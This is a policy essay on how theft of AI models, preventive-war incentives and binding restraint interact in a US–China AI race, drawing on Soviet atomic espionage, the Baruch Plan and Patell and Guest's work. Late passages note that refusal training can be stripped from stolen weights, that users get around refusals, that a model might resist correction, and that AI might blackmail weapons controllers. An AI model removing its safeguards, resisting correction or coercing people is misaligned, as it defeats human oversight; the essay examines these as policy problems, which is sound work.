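The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one based on the same principle in November 1955. Holloway believes that Soviet scientists discovered the principle themselves. Shortly before their test, they wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it. The Soviet Union was therefore three years behind on the hydrogen bomb, whose design it apparently had not stolen, after being four years behind on the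 atomic bomb, which it had copied. The reactors, factories and trained people it already had by the 1950s mattered more than a stolen design.

Theft helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly, but the American lead in number of weapons then grew. Holloway puts the American arsenal at more than 20,000 weapons by 1960 and the Soviet one at perhaps a tenth of that. The Soviet Union set out to match American numbers only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It reached rough parity in long-range weapons around 1970, after two decades of industrial effort following the end of the monopoly.

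### From plutonium to model weights

The Soviet Union had a detailed plan of the American bomb in October 1945 but needed almost four more years to build one. Stolen model weights, which a thief could run at once, are closer to a finished bomb than to a plan. Stolen training methods are more like what Fuchs supplied, so a delay like the one the Soviets faced in obtaining uranium and building up their industry would protect an AI leader more if its methods were stolen than if its weights were.

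AI models also become obsolete much faster than atomic bombs did. The first Soviet bomb copied a four-year-old American design, but it could still destroy a city. A four-year-old AI model would be of little use against current ones, so a single theft would do less lasting damage to an AI lead than to the atomic monopoly. Some abilities might keep their value for longer, though. A stolen model that could find a way into a power grid's control system would remain dangerous until the operators fixed the flaw, even if the leader's newest model was far more advanced.

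Control of chips resembles control of uranium, but it may last longer because uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it, and advanced chips can't be found by prospecting. The CIA's analysts trusted their estimate of Soviet uranium so much that they explained away good evidence that it was wrong. An estimate of the AI lead based mainly on how many chips China is thought to have could fail in the same way.

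Wellerstein describes two views of secrecy from the late 1940s. Many scientists called it pointless, because anyone could discover the same laws of nature. Generals such as Groves valued it as a way to make a rival's project slower and more expensive, even if it could not prevent a bomb. The second view suits AI better, since nobody expects secrecy to permanently keep a rival from building advanced models. But espionage shortened the atomic monopoly by only one or two years, leaving most of it intact, while the same loss could erase the American lead in AI, which Anthropic wants to be 12 to 24 months.

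The United States also learned within weeks of the first Soviet test that its monopoly was over, because a nuclear explosion spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect. Running a stolen model inside a Chinese data center would produce no comparable signal, so an American government could keep planning around a lead it had already lost.

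## How the trailing side sees a large lead, and what expected theft changes

Proposals for a lasting democratic lead treat theft as a threat to that lead, but theft may also affect whether the trailing side tolerates being behind. A government that expects to fall far behind for good has more reason to act beforehand than one that expects to copy the leader's work within months. The strength of that reason depends on what a large AI lead could let the leader do to a country that has nuclear weapons, as China does.

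### The fear of a decisive strategic advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who urge the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect the race to be very dangerous, because China can reason the same way. If the United States could not tolerate coming second, neither could China, which would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival.

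Superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence by removing a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A trailing state that expected both would have to strike before the leader finished building it. Katzke and Futerman think such a state might choose a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not escalate.

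In their view, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, if it can hide the project, or if its rivals think they can still win. Rivals' ignorance would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project that needs so many chips would be hard to hide. The remaining possibility is a close race, in which rivals think they can still win. Expected theft could have a similar effect, because a rival that counts on stealing the leader's best model may not feel that it has lost, however far behind its own models are.

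Katzke and Futerman also point out that supporters of a lead have given China grounds for worry. Amodei's first entente essay, for example, called for "robust military superiority". Chinese strategists, by contrast, think stability between nuclear powers depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other.

### Chinese statements about an AI monopoly

In public, Chinese officials object to an American lead mainly as a monopoly and a form of containment. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on June 5 that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries. Global Times' fuller account, *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), adds that China wants an "equal-footed" and non-discriminatory environment for AI development and has proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.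 The same month, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized Anthropic's paper on 2028 for urging Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue.

The language became sharper in September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a global AI slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

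China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry, responding to the American agencies' accusations about distillation, said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Experts interviewed in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) rejected the idea that AI is winner-take-all, arguing that a winner would face the same safety risks as everyone else.

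Some Chinese AI researchers are more alarmed than the officials sound. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most of the replies Zhang read supported Liu. Liu describes a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak models, but does not mention an American attack.

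Zhang also says that when political analysts in Beijing interpret American AI policy, they study company accounts and opinion polls, look for a coordinated plot against China, and often miss how sincerely people such as Amodei hold their beliefs. If Zhang is right, these analysts will probably discount American promises that a lead would be purely defensive.

These statements are weak evidence of what China's leaders fear. A government that is behind in a technology benefits from calling it the common property of humanity, and most of the outlets quoted here belong to the Chinese state. None of the statements mentions China's nuclear deterrent or threatens force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. But a government that thought its deterrent was in danger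 would have good reason not to say so. China plainly regards a permanent American lead as illegitimate, but nobody outside its government knows whether it also sees such a lead as a threat to its survival.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks a nuclear power has much less to fear than Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes. In his chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state used to have to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons, it can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has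 not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. An AI lead would make the leader stronger without making it more willing to risk nuclear war.

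To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent planner could not estimate its chance of success with any confidence. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Hackers might still disable those systems, but only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

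Missile defense is even harder, because the attacker has so many ways to get around it. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle warheads into the enemy's country or leave them on the seabed. Fearon writes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defenses.

Fearon answers much of Aschenbrenner's case that a lead would defeat deterrence. His argument is particularly strong against a lead of one or two years in AI models, because the leader would still have to build and test the hardware while its rival took countermeasures. It is weaker if AI speeds up industry as well as research, since the rival's countermeasures also take time. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that efforts to restore deterrence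 could cause a costly and dangerous arms race. He has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that anyone can know in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare people who wonder about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that leaders who feared a first strike might be quick to use their weapons in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

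Even if a secure nuclear deterrent kept China safe from conquest, China could still worry that an American lead in AI would end its hopes of taking Taiwan. Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's survival is at stake, and Fearon expects AI to help armies take or hold less vital territory.

### How likely a preventive attack is

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyzed three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) might tempt a state to start one. They judge war unlikely, but conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one, so the leader may be more likely than the trailing side to start such a war.

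The estimate is low partly because an attack would be hard to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticizes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal that each country threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects to deter it from seeking dominance. The essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would also be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable.

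Karl Mueller of RAND suggests, in the Perry World House collection, that China's leaders might be content to let the United States develop general intelligence first, then steal the results and try to use them more effectively than the Americans. Attacking American labs would then be counterproductive, since it would damage the research China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Beijing may doubt whether Washington could control a system built by a private company.

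Rendall and his co-authors think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but they do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is far from clear evidence of rapid self-improvement, but a worried government would look for this kind of evidence.

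Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Discussing Burdette and Demelash's work in *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) writes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become may give them a reason to attack. Anthropic faces this dilemma whenever it publishes forecasts of an overwhelming American advantage.

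### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two rivals could usually both do better by agreeing to the division that a war would probably produce. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future power, but no court can hold it to the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell showed that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast, and Monteiro applied the commitment problem to weak states facing a dominant one.

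A simple calculation, using assumed numbers rather than estimates, shows how this works. Two sides divide a prize worth 1, such as influence in East Asia, in each of ten periods. They can fight in the first period, and the winner then takes all ten prizes, so a side with probability *q* of winning can expect 10*q* from a war.

If they do not fight, power shifts once, and the declining side's chance of winning changes from *q* to *q′*. The side that has gained power makes all the later offers, and it offers only just enough to prevent a war. The declining side can therefore expect 9*q′* from the remaining nine periods. The most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + 9*q′*. It fights if war is worth more than that, which means

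10*q* − 9*q′* > 1.

Suppose the trailing side has a 40% chance of winning now and expects only a 20% chance once the leader has put its new models to use. War is worth 4 to the trailing side and peace is worth at most 2.8, so it fights. The leader could prevent this by giving up the first prize and a third of every later one, which would raise the value of peace to 4. But both sides know that once the trailing side's chance fell to 20%, the leader would need to give it only a fifth of each prize.

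### How expected theft changes the calculation

If the trailing side expects to steal enough of the leader's work to keep its chance of winning at 35%, peace can be worth as much as 4.15 to it. That is more than it would get from a war, so it waits.

If the trailing side can steal enough to raise its chance of winning a war to 50%, the leader's chance falls from 60% to 50%, making the leader the declining side. War now is worth 6 to the leader and peace at most 5.5, so the leader is tempted to attack before the theft takes effect.

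| What both sides expect | Trailing side's chance, now and later | Declining side | 10*q* − 9*q′* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 40%, then 20% | Trailing side | 2.2 | Trailing side fights |
| Theft offsets most of the shift | 40%, then 35% | Trailing side | 0.85 | Peace |
| Theft more than offsets the shift | 40%, then 50% | Leader | 1.5 | Leader fights |

With these starting odds, neither side wants to fight if the trailing side's later chance of winning is between about 33% and 44%. Expected theft therefore reduces the incentive to fight when it offsets a shift that the trailing side fears, but increases it when it does much more than offset that shift.

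The leader also tolerates a smaller decline than the trailing side, about four percentage points compared with nearly seven. A stronger side can already expect a larger share of the first prize, so its rival has less left to offer as compensation for later losses. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a war to preserve a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one, although they reached it by analyzing scenarios.

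Theft may also fail. If a successful theft would give the trailing side a 50% chance and a failed one would leave it with 20%, that side waits only if it thinks the theft is at least 44% likely to succeed. Better security could therefore give a rival that had been willing to wait a reason to attack, as it would if the leader cut the theft's chance of success from 60% to 30%.

This does not justify leaving model weights unprotected, because weak security lets in other thieves too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House collection that the United States and China both want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and smaller states. He thinks each might benefit if the other had strong security, just as each would rather the other guarded its nuclear weapons well.

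The leader's incentive to attack would be strongest after it discovered a theft and before the thief had turned the stolen model into military power. That period could last months or years, but if the leader discovered the theft late, an attack could prevent little.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The calculation assumes that both sides know the present and future chances of winning, and in a contest over AI they probably would not. Rendall and his co-authors point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of AI models are imprecise. Hackers might also have broken into one side's military systems without its knowledge. Both sides could therefore go to war expecting to win.

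Disagreement about who would win can cause a war even when power is not shifting. Suppose the winner would take a prize worth ten points. The leader thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the trailing side puts its own chance at 40%. Ignoring losses from the fighting, the leader expects seven points from a war and the trailing side expects four. These add up to eleven, so no division of the ten points can satisfy both sides unless they expect to lose at least one point between them in the fighting.

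Theft makes such disagreements more likely, because the thief knows what it has taken and the victim may not. A trailing side that has secretly stolen a model may be confident that it will have a 35% chance of winning a later fight, while the leader expects that chance to fall to 20%. Neither has any reason to attack at first. The risk of a fight comes later, when the leader offers 20% of the prize to a rival that expects to get 35% by fighting. The trailing side could reveal the theft to get better terms, but the leader might think it was bluffing, or find the leak and close it.

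The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the leader believes theft will raise its rival's chance to 50% when theft will only keep it at 35%, the leader may attack to stop a decline that isn't happening. The dispute over how much distillation has helped China shows how easily the leader could make this mistake.

The trailing side can also overestimate its own spies. It may wait because it expects them to succeed, then learn that the leader has caught them or changed its systems. A peace that depended on that expectation could end suddenly, when the trailing side was already further behind.

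Ignorance may sometimes make war less likely. Mistaken American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb, for example, may have helped keep the peace. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about artificial general intelligence could strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure. A careful government that is unsure of the odds has reason to wait for better information, as long as it thinks it can still act later.

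### What an attack would settle, and what it would cost

The calculation also assumes that a war decides everything for ten periods. An attack on data centers would probably only delay the leader, which could rebuild them and restore its models from copies. Suppose a strike was certain to work, involved no losses, and kept the trailing side's chance at 40% for three more periods before it fell to 20%. The trailing side would get a total of 2.8, the same as it could get from the most generous peace. If the strike delayed the leader for less time than that, it would not be worth making, even with no losses.

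Only very high costs prevent the war. If a war would cost the declining side the same now or later, its rival can use the threat of that cost to drive a harder bargain later, so the cost makes peace less attractive as well as war. In the case without theft, the trailing side stops wanting to fight when a war would cost it more than three times the value of the prize. The leader that expects to fall to 50% stops when the cost is more than five times that value.

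A nuclear war would harm either side far more than winning all ten prizes would help it, so the calculation does not predict that the United States and China will fight one. It is more useful for predicting less drastic actions, such as sabotage or cyberattacks, and how much risk each side might run in a crisis over Taiwan. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, although an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much. Threatening to damage China's AI industry in return might not work either, because a state that was losing the race might gladly accept damage to both sides' industries.

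Fearon's argument about deterrence bears on the size of the shift as well as the cost of war. If nuclear weapons continue to protect a trailing power's vital interests, even a large AI lead will change its prospects mainly on lesser issues, so it will have less fear for expected theft to offset. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the trailing side's chance of defending itself might fall almost to zero. Expected theft would then do the most to discourage an attack, but only if the trailing side expected the theft to be very successful. In the illustration, a trailing side that expected its chance to fall from 40% to 5% would wait only if it expected theft to raise that chance back to at least 33%.

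AI is also unlikely to produce a single shift in power followed by nine quiet periods. The leader's advantage would grow with each new model and shrink with each successful theft, so the two sides might alternate in decline. A theft that reassured the trailing side one year would not guarantee that it could steal again the next. A government that feared for its deterrent would therefore want limits on the leader's power that did not depend on continued theft.

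## Restraint and binding commitments by the leading state

A government that fears a rival's future power wants limits on it, and the rival can offer some itself. Scholars use the term strategic restraint for a leading state's decision to limit how it uses its power so that weaker states will accept its position. Restraint becomes binding when institutions, treaties or technical limits make it hard to reverse. If a leader in AI could bind itself convincingly, the trailing side would have less reason to attack it or to steal its technology for safety.

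### Ikenberry's bargain

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asked what a state does with the power it gains by winning a great war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept. To build such an order, it has to overcome their fear that it will later dominate or abandon them.

Institutions allow the leading state to strike a bargain with weaker ones. The leader agrees to act through shared rules and organizations, which make its behavior more predictable and give weaker states a say. In return, weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the leader and will probably still suit it after its power has declined. Ikenberry compares this arrangement to a constitution. He writes that constitutional orders "limit the returns to power". People who lose an election accept the result because the winners cannot use one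 victory to rule forever.

He expects the bargain to work best when the gap in power is wide and the states are democracies. A leader that is far ahead is better able to trade immediate gains for lasting ones, and weaker states have more to gain from limits on it. Democracies make decisions more openly and give foreign governments more chances to be heard, so their commitments are more believable.

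In 1815, Britain had to deal mostly with monarchies, and a proposed security guarantee failed largely because they could not make binding commitments, as the eccentric personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander of Russia showed. In 1919 a bargain was possible, but Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the allies' conflicting interests prevented it. In 1945 the United States had a larger lead than the leading state had in 1815 or 1919, and its main partners were or soon became democracies. By 1951 it had led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It kept as much freedom for itself as it could, but its allies gained regular ways to influence its policy. Ikenberry considers the survival of this arrangement after the Soviet threat ended the best evidence for his theory.

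This mainly explains why the leader's partners accepted its power. Glaser (2019) criticizes the concept of a liberal international order for focusing on relations among members and neglecting relations with states outside. *Rise and Fall of the Liberal International Order* (2018) uses the term "bounded order" for institutions with limited membership. NATO was one, with the Soviet Union outside it, and an AI coalition of democracies would be another, with China outside.

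Ikenberry gives one example of a reassured outsider. He argues that Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. This was part of the collapse of Soviet power that Amodei had in mind when he wrote of an "eternal 1991". But the Soviet Union's failing economy left it little choice, and its thousands of nuclear weapons let it feel fairly safe anyway. NATO later admitted several of Moscow's former allies, which shows that the terms of such a bargain can change after the weaker side accepts it.

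A lead in AI would meet only some of Ikenberry's conditions. The gap might be wide and the leading state would be a democracy, but China is not. The leading states he studied also offered restraint after a war had destroyed the old order, whereas the leader in AI would be dealing with an undefeated nuclear power.

### Whether institutions can bind a strong state

Randall Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted its central idea. Henry Nau quotes Schweller's main objection in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters between Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Schweller argued that an institution controlled by a strong state can bind only the weaker members, while one the strong state does not control has no power to bind it. He thought that America's allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions,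 and that the institutions resulted from this peace. John Mearsheimer, another realist, had argued in the 1990s that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own.

The American record gives this objection some support. A review of Ikenberry's work in The American Prospect points out that the United States abandoned the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system on its own in the early 1970s, paid little attention to its allies' views on Vietnam, invaded Grenada and Panama, and bombed Iraq and Kosovo without UN approval. A defender of Ikenberry can say that the bargain held where it applied, since none of these was an attack on an ally, but that defense would not cover China, which would not be an ally either.

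Robert Jervis conceded that institutions rarely stop a great power at the moment of decision, but argued that they matter earlier, by changing what the state wants and can do. Officials get used to working with allies, and interest groups form around the arrangements. Institutions can also keep a state from acquiring certain weapons. Germany has no nuclear weapons, largely because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Jervis saw a similar effect inside governments. British, German and American officers disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, which made the weapons less attractive to leaders in the Second World War.

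Jervis also admitted that the power and insularity of the United States let it resist much of this influence. Habits and interest groups form over years, which would be too slow if AI shifted power suddenly. His point about capabilities applies better to AI, because a leader that has never built a dangerous capability cannot use it on short notice, even if its government later wants to.

### The Baruch Plan

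In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. The offer grew out of an American report that drew heavily on the ideas of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). On June 14 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under his plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere. According to a history by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

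Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and work out how to enforce the ban afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, by contrast, the United States would reduce its stockpile in stages, taking each step only after a further stage of control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet government replied that it could not negotiate fairly while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

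The two sides also disagreed about the veto. The United States argued that controls would be useless if a state that broke the treaty could block its own punishment, a newspaper reported that July (Papers Past). That is hard to dispute, but the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in those years, so by giving up the veto the Soviet Union would have given its rival's friends the power to punish it.

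The plan had a serious flaw as a way for a monopolist to bind itself, because the United States would have bound itself last. It would have kept some of its bombs until the final stage, and its scientists would still have known how to build more afterward. The Soviet Union would have had to open its atomic sites and stop its own project much earlier.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with a fairer sequence. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway, uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to show how carefully they managed the talks. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Holloway does not take this as evidence that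 they wanted a deal. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his.

In the commission's final vote, ten members supported its report, which included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

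Espionage may have made the American offer less attractive. By October 1945 Soviet intelligence had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, so Stalin could expect to end the monopoly himself without accepting inspectors. A trailing state that expects to steal or build what the leader has will concede little in exchange for the leader's restraint.

### Power shifts and type shifts

The Baruch Plan needed Soviet agreement because it would have limited both sides. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper by researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers what the United States could do alone. Patell and Guest define "restraint" as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy to do so. They call such an attack on a country's survival "trampling". Restraint is meant to make preventive war less likely,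 though they do not claim it is the best way to do that.

They see two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a promise has to hold after the leading state has become far stronger. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial once AI has multiplied that state's economy, and allies' disapproval would matter less if it no longer needed them. The type shift problem is that the leading state's intentions can change. Elections bring in new people, and power may change those already in office. In June 2026, for example, a single Commerce Department order cut off even citizens of allied countries from two American models.

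Patell and Guest use a mathematical model to show why some costly gestures are unconvincing. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the trailing side does not know which. The leader can make a costly gesture, and the trailing side then decides whether to attack. If the trailing side does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader would lose 10 in a war, and that in peace an aggressive leader would gain 50 by exploiting its rival while a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because peace saves it 10 and gives it the chance to gain 50. The aggressive leader will therefore accept any loss that the restrained one will, so the trailing side can't use sunk costs, which the leader bears at once,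 to tell the two apart. Installment costs, which the leader bears later regardless of what it does, fail for the same reason.

The other two kinds of cost depend on what the leader does with its advantage:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it stop an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow rules | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | No |
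| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if breaking it costs at least 50 |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the assets are worth at least 50 |

Tying hands and reducible costs do better because they can make trampling unprofitable. They generally do not reveal whether the leader is aggressive, because aggressive and non-aggressive leaders both make the promise and keep it. The trailing side therefore does not need to know which type it faces. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up. It then refuses to make the promise, and the trailing side learns that the leader is aggressive but attacks.

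It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a commitment large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. A reducible cost such as a deposit avoids that problem because the loss is material. But the deposit would have to be worth as much as dominating a rival, and no government is likely to hand over that much.

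Patell and Guest also calculate when a possible change of intentions would ruin a promise. If a restrained leader has a probability *p* of turning aggressive, the trailing side waits only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*,

where *c* is what a war would cost it and *V* is what it would lose by being trampled. If a war would be half as bad as being trampled, it waits as long as *p* is no more than 50%. Patell and Guest apply this formula even when the leader has tied its hands. In their own model, however, a penalty of 50 would also stop a leader that turned aggressive later. The formula therefore matters mainly when the penalty is too small and the trailing side has to rely on the leader's good intentions.

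The model assumes that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage. In practice, China's leaders may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. If they gave each an even chance, given the ones before it, the danger would be one in eight, and a promise that halved the last probability would reduce it to one in sixteen. The promise also needs to last only until China catches up. This is the most persuasive part of Patell and Guest's case. It makes restraint easier to believe when the lead is small or temporary, but a leader trying to make its lead permanent would have to promise much more.

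### Taking the option away

A leading state could try to make it impossible for itself to dominate a rival, rather than punishing itself for doing so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States could build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that can but refuses to do so even when the government asks.

Both versions face severe problems. Dangerous abilities tend to appear as models become more capable in general, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users also regularly get around models' refusals. A harmless-looking model could still help discover a material or manufacturing method that the government then used in weapons. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, the guarantee would also have to pass from each model to the next. A model that refused to help build any successor without the guarantee might solve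 this, but it would also resist correction if its developers had made a mistake. People could use the same technique to make malicious rules permanent.

Weapons could have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and a missile that shuts down if it enters a rival's airspace. The missile's limit is easier to implement because it depends only on the missile's location. The shield's limit depends on correctly identifying who started a war, and both sides would have reasons to falsify the evidence. Either limit would reassure China only if most of the American arsenal had it.

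### One promise, from text to inspection

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. This would extend to AI a promise the United States has already made in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

Publishing the text is easy, and China could read it. The government could also make the text harder to change, for example by requiring a public process for amendments and audits whenever someone removed the guarantee. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a quick attack by machines might have fallen outside it.

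Next, the developer has to train the model to follow the text. China would want evidence that the training had worked, which would require testing the model with many difficult requests. Even if the model passed every test, the Pentagon might use an altered version, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. Inspectors would therefore have to check repeatedly that the model in use was the one they had tested.

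Finally, China would need to know that the United States had no secret model that lacked the guarantee. This is the hardest step. To rule out a hidden model, inspectors might have to track most of the advanced chips in the country and look for undeclared data centers. Nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably between rivals. Special hardware might one day enforce limits inside the chips, but the designers whom Patell and Guest cite expected it to need several more years of development.

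Each step also gives China something it could use to catch up. Inspectors who tested a model at length could collect its answers for distillation. With access to the weights, they could copy the model, and they could learn the developer's methods from training records. A list of data centers would help China plan an attack on them. Patell and Guest note that verification is especially difficult when American developers want to keep their methods secret. A leader hoping to stay 12 to 24 months ahead would want that secrecy. Some leakage might be acceptable to a leader that cared only about avoiding war, since a smaller lead would frighten China less.

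Neutral inspectors, or automated tests that reported only whether a model had passed, would leak less information. But China would have to trust the inspectors or the software, and an American company would probably have written much of that software.

Assets held in escrow by a third party would be easier to check. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. China could count the chips without learning how American models work. But if American companies ran their best models on those chips, the weights would also be abroad, where they might be easier to steal. Using the chips for less sensitive work would avoid this risk but make them less valuable as a deposit. A leader strong enough to overpower China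 might also be able to take the chips back by force, though it would have to act against China and the host country at the same time.

### Proposals from RAND and CSIS

Patell and Guest cite three shorter proposals from 2026 as related to their own. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. This promise would protect a rival's laboratories, while the one Patell and Guest propose would protect the rival's survival. Mazarr also suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities, but he admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan therefore depends mainly on resilience, which includes dispersing and concealing parts of the American AI industry. Those measures would make an attack harder, but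 they would also make it harder to prove that no secret models exist.

Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, aim to keep as many options open as possible for American leaders in a world with advanced AI. A state binds itself by giving up options, so their strategy is closer to self-protection than to reassurance. Its practical advantage is that the United States would not need China to believe any promise, but it would do less than binding would to calm a rival that feared for its survival.

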